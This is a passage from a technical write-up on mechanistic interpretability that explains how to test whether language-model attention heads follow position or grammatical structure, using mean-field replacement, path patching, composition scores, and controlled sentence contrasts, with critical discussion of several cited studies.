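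Replacing many heads at once tests more broadly how much a model needs attention that responds to its input. Hassid and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, averaged the attention matrices of BERT and similar models over many inputs, so that each weight depended on the two positions but not on the words. They then trained classifiers on the altered models' outputs. Replacing every matrix lowered performance by an average of only 8 percent relative to classifiers trained on the original models' outputs, and replacing half the matrices lowered it little or not at all. However, a newly trained classifier can adapt to the altered model, unlike the later layers that read a single replaced head.

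Other researchers have built fixed patterns into a model from the start. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) cites a 2020 translation model in which all but one head in each encoder layer had a fixed positional pattern, with no loss of quality. This is good evidence that a model can rely largely on positional heads, but a head that learned its own pattern may still use the content of the tokens, so we have to test each head separately.

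Causal scrubbing, introduced by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), is a more general version of the same test. We start with a hypothesis about which features of the input matter to each part of the model. We then replace each part's activation with its activation on another text that shares those features. If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change.

For example, if a head carries only the identity of the previous token, we can swap in its output from any other text that has the same previous token without changing the model's predictions. Redwood tested an account of this kind for induction heads in a small two-layer model. The simple version, in which the heads look for a position whose previous token matches the current one, explained only about a third of the heads' benefit. A refined version explained most of it. A head that usually attends one token back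 can thus depend on details that the name "previous-token head" leaves out, which is a reason to report the share of the benefit that an account explains instead of a pass or fail.

### Averaging by token instead of distance

Adler and colleagues use a different average, which they call a mean field. For each pair of tokens *s* and *t*, they measure the average attention that *s* gives to *t* when *t* appears earlier in the text, and call it $W_{st}$. On a new text, they rescale these averages so that they sum to one. In the simple case where no token repeats, the replacement for the head's output is

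$$\hat{z} = \sum_{t} \hat{A}_{st}\, \mu_t, \qquad \hat{A}_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average value vector for token *t*, and both sums run over the tokens in the text. The result depends on which tokens are present but not on their order. "Old" would give "these" the same weight whether it was one token back or fifty. Averaging by distance instead keeps the order and ignores which tokens are present.

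The mean field also replaces the value vectors, so it tests whether a head does anything specific to the text at hand. It doesn't test attention alone, because a rise in loss could come from the wrong attention, the wrong values or both.

Adler and colleagues replaced every head in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B in this way on four kinds of prompt. The induction prompts repeat part of a random sequence, so the model can predict the next token by copying. The few-shot prompts give five examples of a task, such as "hot: cold", and then a new word. The third kind is ordinary web text. The fourth is a control that uses the same random sequences, cut off before anything repeats, so the next token is unpredictable. They also shuffled the earlier tokens in each prompt and ran the unmodified model. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats.

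| Model | Prompts | Mean field replaces heads | Shuffled context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Induction | 9.19 | 7.09 |
| GPT-2 small | Few-shot | 9.90 | 5.86 |
| GPT-2 small | Web text | 2.36 | 2.53 |
| GPT-2 small | Random control | −0.82 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Induction | 14.01 | 5.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Few-shot | 18.02 | 6.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Web text | 2.36 | 2.72 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random control | 2.00 | 0.21 |

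On web text, the replacement raises the loss about as much as shuffling the context does, which would make sense if it mainly removes word order. On the random control, it did no harm in GPT-2 but raised Gemma's loss by 2.00 nats, almost as much as on web text, although the paper describes it as harmless on that control. The model had nothing useful to copy from those random contexts, so much of the damage in Gemma may come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. The loss increases on induction and few-shot prompts are too large for this to explain.

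Early in training, the same replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. This held up to about step 100, by which time the loss had fallen by more than three nats. The effect began to grow around step 128 and rose sharply until about step 2,000, by which time induction heads had formed. Adler and colleagues conclude that what the models had learned before the effect began to grow depended on which tokens were present and not on their order. These figures are for replacement at the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up 65 percent of positions. The heads worked as usual at the other positions.

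A second measure in the same paper ranks single heads. For each current token, Adler and colleagues average a head's output over many texts and compare the result with the mean-field prediction. Four previous-token heads in GPT-2 (head 7 in layer 0, head 0 in layer 1, and heads 3 and 5 in layer 2) deviate very little, but this does not necessarily mean that their attention depends on token identity instead of position.

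The scores are low because the measure averages before comparing. If "New" usually precedes "York", a previous-token head at "York" will carry "New" on average, and the mean field already includes that average. On any single text, the head puts nearly all of its attention on one position, while the mean field spreads it over many, as Adler and colleagues point out. A low score is therefore consistent with claim A, but it doesn't mean that we could replace the head with its mean field.

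### Changing only what the head carries

To find out what a head carries, we keep its attention weights and change a value vector. If we replace $v_j = x_j W_{OV}$, the value vector at position *j*, with $v'_j$ from a contrast prompt, the head's output at position *i* becomes

$$\text{output}'_i = \text{output}_i + a_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

The change is largest where the head attends most, and the attention pattern cannot have caused any of it.

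For the example head, we run the model on "this old", store the value vector at "this", and use it to replace the one at "these" in a run on "these old", keeping the attention weight at 0.81. The preference for "keys" falls from 3.0 to −0.4, so the model slightly prefers "key". When we replaced the head's whole output with its output on "this old", the preference fell to −0.6. The value vector at "these" therefore accounts for 3.4 of the 3.6 points. The other 0.2 could come from small differences in attention, or from the value vector at "old" if a layer-0 head had already moved some plural information there.

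"This" and "these" differ in both number and token identity, so the first swap does not separate the two. A second swap does, using the value vector of "those", a different determiner with the same number as "these". The preference stays at 2.9. The model's choice between "key" and "keys" therefore depends on something that "these" and "those" share and "this" lacks, most likely grammatical number. The head may also carry other information, such as the difference between near and far, which this measure would not detect because "these" and "those" both take "keys".

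So far, the results suggest that the example head attends by position, as claim A predicts, and carries number.

A more surprising case is head 2 in layer 1 of GPT-2, which usually attends to the token just before the current one but has the second-highest deviation from the mean field among all 144 heads. Adler and colleagues find that it carries the absolute position of the token it attends to. For this head and four others, between 90 and 99 percent of the variation in output for a given current token lies in the directions that GPT-2 uses for position. At "old" in "these old", such a head would add something like "the previous token was number 57", and very little about "these". Someone looking only at head 2's attention pattern would have put it in the same class as heads that copy the previous word.

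The same paper divides a head's deviation from the mean field into a part due to attention and a part due to values:

$$z - \hat{z} = \underbrace{\sum_t (A_{st} - \hat{A}_{st})\, v_t}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \hat{A}_{st}\,(v_t - \mu_t)}_{\text{values}}$$

Here *z* is the head's real output, $A_{st}$ is the attention it gives token *t* in this text, and $v_t$ is *t*'s value vector there. The first sum is zero if the head attends as it does on average, and the second is zero if each token has its usual value vector. Adler and colleagues express the total as 1 minus the cosine similarity of *z* and $\hat{z}$, then divide it between the two parts.

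In GPT-2, the average deviation on induction prompts was 0.46, of which 0.37 came from attention. This fits the usual account of induction heads, which choose their target by what came before it and not by what it is. In contrast, the heads that move names in the circuit for "Mary" and "John" deviated more in their values on ordinary text. But a large attention part isn't enough to identify this kind of processing. The attention part was still 0.22 on the random control, close to the 0.25 for few-shot prompts, because random tokens seldom appear together in the text used for the averages.

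### Finding the parts that read the output

A head can affect the prediction only if a later component reads its output. The final layer can read that output directly, or a later head or MLP can use it first. Path patching separates the effects of these routes.

We choose a sender, here the example head, and a receiver, such as the layer-5 MLP at "old". We run the model on the original prompt and store all its activations, then run it on the contrast prompt and store the sender's output. We recalculate the receiver's input using the sender's output from the contrast prompt, with everything else held at its original value. We then run the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's output with the one computed from this new input, and let all later parts recompute. The change in the preference measures the importance of the direct route from sender to receiver.

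For the example head, changing only the direct route to the final scores lowers the preference from 3.0 to 2.9, so nearly all of the head's effect passes through later parts of the model. The MLPs at "old" are the first candidates for reading its output, because the head writes to that position and the model predicts the noun there. A later head would be needed only to move the information to another position.

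The effect we measure when patching a route depends on what we hold fixed. If an MLP in layer 2 turns the head's output into a different form that layer 5 then uses, patching the direct route from the head to layer 5 will show no effect, even though layer 5 depends on the head. Letting the MLPs in between respond would include this indirect route, but we wouldn't know which of them mattered. It is safer to test the nearest receivers first and work forwards.

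When the receiver is another attention head, the sender can affect it through its queries, keys or values. Researchers call these Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. In K-composition, an earlier head's output changes a later head's keys, and so changes which positions the later head attends to. Induction heads depend on K-composition. In the "Mrs Dalloway" example, the previous-token head's output at "Dalloway" becomes part of the key there, which is why the induction head attends to that position.

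We can look for K-composition in the weights before running any experiments. An earlier head that attends to position *k* adds $x_k W_{OV}$ to the stream at some later position. If a later head uses that position as a key, this addition contributes $x_i\, W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\top}\, x_k^{\top}$ to the later head's score. The composition score measures the size of the product of the two matrices:

$$\text{K-composition} = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\,(W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}})^{\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F}$$

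Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head's keys don't read, and 1 if it writes in one direction and the keys read only that direction. Two randomly oriented matrices score about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, *d* is 768 and the random score is about 0.04, so a small score can still be well above chance.

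Li ranked all earlier heads by a measure of this kind. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4, usually written 4.11, ranked first of 60 earlier heads for induction heads 5.1 and 5.5, and first of 72 for induction head 6.9. Head 4.11 also scored as the most syntactic head in GPT-2 by Vig and Belinkov's measure, although it attends to the previous token in almost every sentence. In Pythia-410m, head 5.2 ranked first for three induction heads, out of 128, 160 and 176 earlier heads.

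These rankings are good evidence that the heads are connected, but the three results for 4.11 are not independent. A head whose output lies in widely used directions could rank first for many later heads, whatever they do. Comparing 4.11's rank for induction heads with its rank for other later heads would test this. Ranking first also doesn't mean that 4.11 is the only head supplying the induction heads. Adler and colleagues name three other GPT-2 heads (1.0, 2.3 and 2.5) as previous-token heads that feed the induction circuit.

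An intervention on head 4.11 supports the connection. Li split its query-key matrix into a symmetric part, which gives the same score when the query and key swap places, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign. Removing the antisymmetric part changes where the head attends but not its value vectors. This removal raised the loss on an induction task by about 50 percent, from 0.21 to roughly 0.32, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from about 0.81 to 0.73. On ordinary text, removing the antisymmetric part from any single head raised the loss by at most 0.02.

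The same change to the induction heads raised the loss to 1.77 for head 5.1, but only by about 0.03 for heads 5.5 and 6.9. Head 4.11 has the highest composition score with all three, so we can't infer from a strong connection in the weights how much the model relies on the receiving head.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* tests the link by ablating previous-token heads as a group. The task uses 2,000 sequences of random tokens. In each sequence, a pair A B appears once, A appears again later, and the model has to predict B. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

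| Model | Previous-token heads ablated | Before | After | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05 | 0.00 | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

The direction of the effect is the same in all three models, but the models could barely do the task to begin with. At baseline, OLMo gave 20 correct answers out of 2,000 (1 percent), Pythia gave 81 and OLMoE gave 96. A fall from 20 correct answers to none is unlikely to be chance, but we can learn little from it about how the model performs induction when it succeeds.

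The random controls are also weak. In all three models, their accuracies are identical to the control accuracies in a different experiment, which ablated three or four induction heads. A new draw of eight or nine heads from other layers is unlikely to give the same three figures, so the paper probably reused the old controls. If so, the controls match neither the number of previous-token heads nor their layers. In OLMoE, ablating the control heads alone lowered accuracy by 3.50 points, compared with the 4.80 points lost by ablating the previous-token heads.

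A check in the paper's appendix raises a further doubt about the task. For another set of heads in Pythia 1B, ablating one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4.05 to 36.05 percent. Ablating eight more random sets gave an average accuracy of 8.02 percent, with a range from 0.65 to 28.30. The model can evidently do much better on these sequences than its baseline accuracy, and something else in the network may be suppressing the right answer. Follow-up ablations did not reveal the cause.

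Removing a previous-token head takes its output away from every later part of the model, and many of those parts may use it, so this experiment would not show K-composition even with a strong baseline and fresh controls. To show that the induction heads' keys need that output, we would have to path-patch the previous-token heads' output into those keys alone. The weights and the ablation fit the standard account, but that test would strengthen the case for each connection.

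### Tracing number agreement through a model

Yao and colleagues traced a grammatical signal from the word that supplies it to the parts of the model that use it. After phrases such as "The guard near the doctors", Pythia 1B scored the verb that agreed with the subject an average of 3.48 higher than the one that didn't. Their final circuit has one attention head and 18 individual MLP neurons.

Ten of the neurons are at the subject noun, in layers 1 to 12. They respond strongly to plural nouns, with average activations between 1.0 and 3.6, but stay near −0.1 for singular nouns and near zero for verbs, adjectives and other words. The circuit therefore seems to represent "singular" as the absence of a plural signal. Most of the plural nouns in this test came from a search for words ending in "-s", so adding verbs such as "runs" to the other words would help check that the neurons respond to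 plural nouns and not to the ending. The circuit leaves out the layer-0 MLP, whose removal damages far more than agreement.

Head 7 in layer 13 (13.7) carries grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Mean-ablating it lowers the preference from 3.48 to 1.15. Replacing its output with its output on the sentence with the opposite number reverses the preference, to −1.25. In both cases, this head accounts for about two thirds of the effect.

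To see where head 13.7 gets its information, Yao and colleagues replaced only what it reads from one position at a time. The subject contributed 0.38, the preposition 0.18, the second noun 0.02 and the determiners almost nothing. The paper describes these figures as fractions of the head's own effect. They are more likely to be fractions of the full difference between the two sentences, because a head that dominated early in training has a figure of 0.50 for the subject and an overall effect of about 0.50. If so, 13.7 gets more than half of its effect from the subject and about a quarter from the preposition.

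Since "near" is the same word in both sentences, an earlier attention head must have brought the number information there. If we had patched only the subject, we would have missed this second route.

The head is unlikely to use a fixed distance, because the prepositions range from "near" to "to the side of", so the subject is three tokens back in some sentences and six in others. In "these old", the determiner is one token back, so an early positional head can attend to it. This difference may partly explain why the transport head for agreement is in such a late layer. In ten separately trained copies of Pythia-410m, the leading head was also in the last third of the network.

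Yao and colleagues then tested how much of the head's 256-dimensional output carries number. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping the activation along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. Swapping this one direction lowered the preference from 3.48 to −1.50, slightly further than swapping the whole output. Swapping the other 255 dimensions did not lower it (3.71). This second swap is an important control, because a trained direction might be only one way of steering the model. If the model had also used number information elsewhere in the head's output, swapping those dimensions should have lowered the preference.

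This would be a good next test for the example head. If one direction in its output accounted for the whole effect on "keys", and swapping the rest of the output had no effect on the model's other behaviour, then "carries number" would be close to a full description of the head. If swapping the rest damaged other predictions, the head would carry more than number.

The remaining eight neurons read the signal in layers 14 and 15, at the position where the model predicts the verb. One is active when the subject is plural and raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have". Another does the same for singular verbs. But five of the eight reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating all five increases that preference by 24.7 percent. The overall effect of a transport head can therefore understate how strongly the neurons that read its signal respond, because some of their effects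 cancel out.

Together, the head and the 18 neurons have a necessity of 78 percent and a sufficiency of 83 percent. Intervening on the same head and every neuron in the same layers and positions raises necessity to 83 percent and sufficiency to 88 percent, but involves about 6,000 times as many neurons.

To find out which neurons work with which head, Yao and colleagues used a method similar to path patching. For a neuron *n* before the head *h*, they swapped the neuron's activation and measured its sufficiency, *S*(*n*). They then repeated the swap while holding what the head reads from that position at its original value. For a neuron after the head, they swapped the head's output and then repeated this with the neuron restored to its original activation:

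$$R_{n \to h} = S(n) - S(n;\ h \text{ blocked}), \qquad R_{h \to n} = S(h) - S(h;\ n \text{ restored})$$

The drop in a neuron's sufficiency when a head is blocked is the part of the neuron's effect that passes through that head. They compared this routed effect for 13.7 and for 15.7, the leading head early in training. Suppose a neuron alone has a sufficiency of 6 percent, which falls to 2 percent with 13.7 blocked and to 5 percent with 15.7 blocked. Its routed effects are 4 and 1 percentage points, so 13.7 accounts for 80 percent of their total.

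These shares describe only how a neuron's effect splits between the two heads. A neuron before the heads was included if blocking both removed at least 5 percent of its effect, so it could count as belonging to one head even if 95 percent of its effect went elsewhere. Yao and colleagues used the thresholds only to colour a diagram. For a claim about a particular neuron, we should report both the share and how much of the neuron's total effect passes through the two heads.

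The assignments changed during training. At step 2,000, head 15.7 had the highest score, 49 percent (the lower of its necessity and sufficiency), and head 13.7 was not among the top five. By the end, 13.7 scored 67 percent and 15.7 only 4 percent. Many of the same neurons remained important throughout, but by the end they worked mainly with 13.7. The model's accuracy on agreement was high at both points (99.0 and 94.8 percent), so it gave little sign of the change. A connection found at one checkpoint therefore needs to be tested again at another.

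Which components read a head's output can also depend on the sentence. The circuit's sufficiency stayed between 81 and 88 percent when Yao and colleagues added adjectives or an opening phrase, but fell to 42 percent when they put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The adverb changes the token at which the model makes its prediction, and they suggest that the eight reading neurons may work only directly after a noun phrase. So the components that read the example head's output at "old" may not be the ones that read it at a different kind of word.

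## Contrasting inputs that need the linguistic function with inputs that do not

We can also test the example head on phrases for which claims A and B predict different effects on the model's choice of noun. We usually have to build these phrases ourselves, because distant grammatical partners are rare in ordinary text. In Vig and Belinkov's Wikipedia sentences, the chance that two tokens are in a dependency relation falls from 42 percent for neighbours to 7 percent for tokens five apart and 2 percent for tokens ten apart.

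### Crossing relation with distance

In "these old", the word that shows number is both the determiner and the token just before "old". A two-by-two design separates these two properties. Inserting "very" moves the determiner further from "old" without changing its grammatical role, while replacing "these" with the numeral "two" changes the role but not the distance. Each phrase has a singular partner: "this old", "this very old", "one old" or "one very old".

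Ablating the head at "old" should do damage whenever the number word is one token back under claim A, and whenever the number word is the determiner under claim B.

| Phrase | Number word | Claim A predicts | Claim B predicts | Preference for "keys" | Loss from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| these old | Determiner, one back | Large loss | Large loss | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| these very old | Determiner, two back | Little loss | Large loss | 2.6 | 0.1 |
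| two old | Numeral, one back | Large loss | Little loss | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| two very old | Numeral, two back | Little loss | Little loss | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The losses are 60, 4, 59 and 4 percent of the original preferences. The loss is about 55 percentage points larger when the number word is one token back instead of two, and less than one point larger when it is a determiner instead of a numeral. This is strong evidence for claim A.

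We need all four phrases. A head that attends one token back only if that token is a determiner would show a large loss on "these old" and a small one on the other three. If we had tested only "these old" and "these very old", we would have mistaken it for an ordinary previous-token head. A large loss on "two very old" would mean the head does something neither claim describes.

The small loss on "these very old" is informative because the model still prefers the plural there by 2.6. If the preference had been close to zero before ablation, there would have been nothing to lose. We ablated the head only at "old". Under claim A, the head at "very" attends to "these", and a later head could then carry the number from "very" to "old". Ablating the head at every position would also disrupt that route and could make claim B look better supported than it is.

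For each type of phrase, we should replace the head's output with its average over the singular and plural versions of that phrase. If we replaced its output on "two old" with the average for determiners, we would also remove whatever else the head does with numerals.

The pair "the two old" and "the one old" tests claim B even if we count numerals as determiners elsewhere, as many grammars do. In both phrases, "the" opens the noun phrase but doesn't show number, so claim B predicts little loss. The example head's loss is 1.6 out of 2.8, which is more than claim B predicts.

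We can also keep the word "these" and change only its role. In "She sold these yesterday", "these" is a pronoun, so no noun phrase is open at "yesterday" and there is no noun to predict. We therefore compare attention instead. The head gives "these" a weight of 0.80, almost the same as in "these old".

### Using more than one pair of sentences

Testing only one phrase in each cell could mislead us. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied number agreement in Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a short list of active features. One feature seemed to respond only to plural nouns for people, such as "children". The model used another feature to choose plural verbs, but only when other words stood between the subject and the verb. If they had tested only "The child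 plays" and "The children play", they could have mistaken the first feature for a general plural marker and missed the second.

They found a similar problem with using a single pair of verbs. The choice between "is" and "are" also involves whether the model predicts a continuation like "is running", so they scored many verb pairs together. We should likewise use many pairs of nouns for the example head, including pairs like "man" and "men", which help distinguish a preference for plurals from a preference for words ending in "-s".

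We should also score both members of each pair. Early in training, the models that Yao and colleagues studied preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was, so they would have looked perfect if tested only on singular subjects. Yao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right, and no model had reached 2 percent accuracy on this measure by step 512.

Pairs should have the same number of tokens, because an extra token shifts the position of every later word. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies this restriction to its test sentences. Singular and plural partners in our design already match in length, but "these very old" is one token longer than "these old". Adding a word before the determiner, as in "with these old", makes the lengths equal and keeps the determiner next to "old".

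Even a well-matched contrast can suggest too narrow a label for a head. If it is built around one construction, it can show that the head matters for that construction but can't rule out that it matters for others. The same paper studied three heads in Pythia 1B that it had linked to filler-gap dependencies, in which a word appears away from its usual place, as "what" does in "what she bought". Multiplying the heads' outputs by a factor above 1 improved or maintained accuracy on several kinds of filler-gap sentence. Based on results on other grammatical constructions, the paper suggests that the heads capture structural dependencies more generally.

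### Nonce words and scrambled text

Sentences with nonce words test whether a head depends on familiar combinations of words. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) builds them by replacing words in real sentences with invented ones of the same part of speech and inflection, drawn from a database of 358,534 one-syllable pseudowords. Researchers call the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

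Both claims predict that in a phrase like "these florpy", the head attends to "these" from the start of the nonce word. The phrase therefore can't distinguish the claims, but it can rule out that the head has only learned common pairs such as "these old". However, tokenizers usually split nonce words into pieces. At the second piece of "florpy", the previous token is the first piece, so a previous-token head would no longer attend to "these". We should either score attention from the first piece or choose nonce words that split the same way in every condition.

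Scrambled text distinguishes the claims. A sequence such as "lamp these river of" has no noun phrases, so claim B gives no reason to expect the head to attend one token back. On random sequences of words, the example head still puts 0.78 of its attention there. A drop in that attention would have been harder to interpret, because scrambled text is so unlike the model's training text.

Swapping neighbouring words is a gentler way to disturb a sentence. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021) compares attention weights before and after each swap. Every swap moves two words by one position, whether or not it crosses a phrase boundary, so the distance moved can't alone explain why some swaps change attention more than others. Attention usually changed more when the swapped words were further apart in the sentence's parse tree. These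 changes partly explained the change in the models' internal representations.

In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) compared rules based on grammar with rules based on word position, and also used nonce words. They gave six models ten labelled examples of a rule and asked whether a new sentence followed it. Some rules came from ordinary grammar, while others depended on position, such as putting "doesn't" in fifth place, which gives "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". For each rule, they selected the 1 percent of MLP and attention output dimensions with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

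The selected dimensions overlapped more between two grammatical rules than between a grammatical rule and a positional one. The dimensions selected for English grammar also overlapped strongly with those for nonce sentences of the same structure, and ablating the English dimensions lowered accuracy on the nonce sentences. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that these parts of the models respond mainly to hierarchical structure.

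However, a model could reject the ungrammatical English sentences by checking only the final word. They all swap the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a", so they all end in a determiner. The nonce version doesn't remove this cue, because each English word always becomes the same nonce word. Some of the shared dimensions may therefore detect a particular final word instead of phrase structure. Including ungrammatical sentences that end in a noun would test this.

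### Splitting words that the model knows whole

Busigin and Pinter used controlled pairs to study detokenization in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They collected 8,933 English words that Llama 2-7B's tokenizer represents as single tokens, then fed the model artificial splits of them, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". The intact word provides a reference for what the model should build from the pieces. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two versions in layer 30 of 32:

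$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(r^{30}_{\text{last piece}},\; r^{30}_{\text{whole word}}\right)$$

Here $r^{30}$ is the residual stream after layer 30. The model's predictions also tend to be closer to those for the intact word when canonicity is higher. The most likely next token matched that of the intact word for 78 percent of splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth. After "advance" and "d", for example, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

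Each pair contained one split that worked and one that failed. In 6,409 pairs, the two splits had the same last piece, such as "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). The state at "or" starts identical in both runs, so any difference must come from the first piece through attention. In another 6,254 pairs, the splits had the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). The first piece available to attention is the same in both runs, so the difference should come from how the model processes the second piece.

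For the pairs with the same last piece, Busigin and Pinter copied the layer-1 attention output at that piece from the successful run into the failed one. They then measured how much closer the late state came to the successful word:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Here *c* is the similarity to the successful word's intact version. The patch raised its average from 0.44 to 0.69, closing 53 percent of the gap to the successful splits, which scored 0.91. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8 percent, so the effect depends on the content of the attention output. The patch also raised agreement with the successful word's most likely next token from 3.5 to 27.6 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for the successful splits.

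Three of the layer's heads were responsible for most of this. Head 27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 percent, and all three together closed 39 percent, well above the 24 percent from adding those two effects. Almost all of the effect came through the value vectors at the first piece. Changing the queries, keys or attention patterns did almost nothing, so the successful splits differ in the information the heads carry, not in where the heads attend. But each input had only a start token and two pieces, so these results are weak evidence about where the heads would attend in a longer text.

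The results for pairs with the same first piece were almost the reverse. Patching the layer-1 attention closed 1 percent of the gap, while patching the layer-1 MLP closed 53 percent. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. The three heads' outputs have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the whole word's token vector, so the heads don't write the finished word.

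Head 27's outputs suggest that it is fairly generic. When two splits had the same first piece but different second pieces, the outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.998. When the first pieces differed, the similarity was 0.144. We would expect this from a head that copies the previous token whatever the current one is.

### Whether a larger effect means a specialised head

As a control, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, paired by their second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". No single token represents "the cat", so canonicity is undefined for these phrases. For both conditions, they instead measured how similar each patched run was to the layer-30 state of the run that supplied the patch. The figures given earlier, 50.8 percent of the gap for split words and 6.2 percent for ordinary phrases, come from this control. They conclude that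 the effect is specific to detokenization rather than a generic property of early attention.

The control shows that patching layer-1 attention doesn't always have such a large effect, but the heads may still do the same copying in split words as elsewhere. That copying could matter more in a split word because the model needs the first piece early to interpret the second.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose layer-1 attention contributes an amount *c* to the difference between the two late states, everything else contributes *r*, and the contributions simply add up. The patch then closes

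$$\frac{c}{c+r}$$

of the gap. If *c* were the same in both conditions, *r* would have to be about equal to *c* for split words and about 15 times *c* for phrases. The larger *r* for phrases is plausible, since later layers also have many chances to carry information from "the" or "a" to "cat". The later parts of the model could therefore produce the eightfold difference even if the heads worked identically.

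The way the pairs were chosen may also have widened the difference. Every pair of split words had to include a success and a failure, with canonicity at least 0.30 apart, so changing a piece matters a great deal in these pairs. The phrases didn't have to meet a similar condition. A fairer comparison would include phrases in which the first word strongly changes the meaning of the second, such as "hot dog" and "old dog".

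The best test would compare the heads' own outputs when only the word boundary differs. We could split "sunset" into "sun" and "set", and compare it with the two words "sun set". In both versions "sun" comes right before the second token, which has a leading space only in the two-word version. We would then replace "sun" with "off" and measure how much the outputs of heads 24, 27 and 28 changed. If they changed equally in both versions, the heads would be generic copiers whose output matters more for split words. If they changed much less when "set" started a new word, the heads would be specialised for joining pieces.

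The existing control doesn't answer this question for those three heads, because it patched the attention output of the whole layer. The similarity of 0.998 for head 27 favours the generic account, but in that test the second token always continued a word.

### Longer words and other models

Longer words take more layers. The state at the last piece had closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, but not until layer 6 for six-piece words. The distance between the pieces also matters. When two three-piece splits differed only in the middle piece, the model closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 3, but when they differed in the first piece, it took until layer 5.

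The pieces in between help pass the information along. Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at these positions in successful runs with those from failed runs. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, and those layers were about one layer later with each step towards the end of the word. Replacing all the positions at once lowered final canonicity by up to 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words. Heads that repeatedly copy from one token back would easily explain this relay, but the relay doesn't prove that the heads are generic.

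Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers involved depended strongly on how the model encodes position. To compare the models, they patched the whole state at the last piece after each layer.

| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed after layer 1 | 80% closed, two pieces | 80% closed, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
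| RoPE | 6 | 52–83% | Layers 1–3 | Layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 51% | Layer 5 | Layer 17 |
| Learned vectors | 5 | 2–26% | Layers 5–10 | Layers 11–17 |

Size and training data don't explain the difference. GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same tokenizer and training data, yet the figure after layer 1 is 83 percent for GPT-J, which uses RoPE, and 4 percent for GPT-Neo, which uses learned vectors. GPT-J is larger than GPT-Neo, but OPT-6.7B, which also uses learned vectors, is larger still and reaches only 16 percent. The pattern is fairly convincing, although the models with learned vectors come from only three families and all use the same tokenizer.

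Busigin and Pinter suggest that RoPE lets a layer-1 head attend precisely to the previous token, while models with learned position vectors must first work out relative positions over several layers. They haven't tested this explanation, and it fits poorly with evidence from the weights of GPT-2 small, where a layer-0 head already favours nearby tokens that complete the current word. The pattern still matters when choosing which heads to test, because looking only at the first two layers of a model with learned position vectors could miss most of the process.

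For all twelve models, the method is limited to words that have an intact version, so it leaves out words that the tokenizer always splits, such as rare names and technical terms. Detokenization probably matters most for these words, and the models were trained far more on their usual splits than on "ta" and "ble".

### Heads that seem to resolve ambiguous words

Rivière and Trott, in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous nouns, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how much a model's representation of "lamb" differed between two sentences, and how well these differences predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. The differences in Pythia-14M explained 15 percent of the variation in the ratings, and those in Pythia-410M explained 52 percent.

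They then looked for heads whose attention from the noun to the cue ("marinated" or "friendly") rose during training as this score improved. Heads 1 and 2 in the third layer of Pythia-14M stood out, and head 2's average attention weight on the cue was 0.76. They needed further tests because the cue was always the previous token.

One test subtracted each head's average attention to the previous token from its attention to the cue. At the end of training, head 2 still showed a significant preference for the cue, and head 1 didn't. But when the cue was moved further back, as in "friendly sort of lamb", only head 1 still followed it. Moving the cue is the better test, because a head can pass the subtraction test without tracking the cue if it attends one token back more strongly from some words than from others.

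The inserted words can also affect attention. Several heads that had not attended to an adjacent cue attended strongly to "of", perhaps because it is so common. We should therefore repeat the test on the example head with "quite", "rather" and "big" in place of "very".

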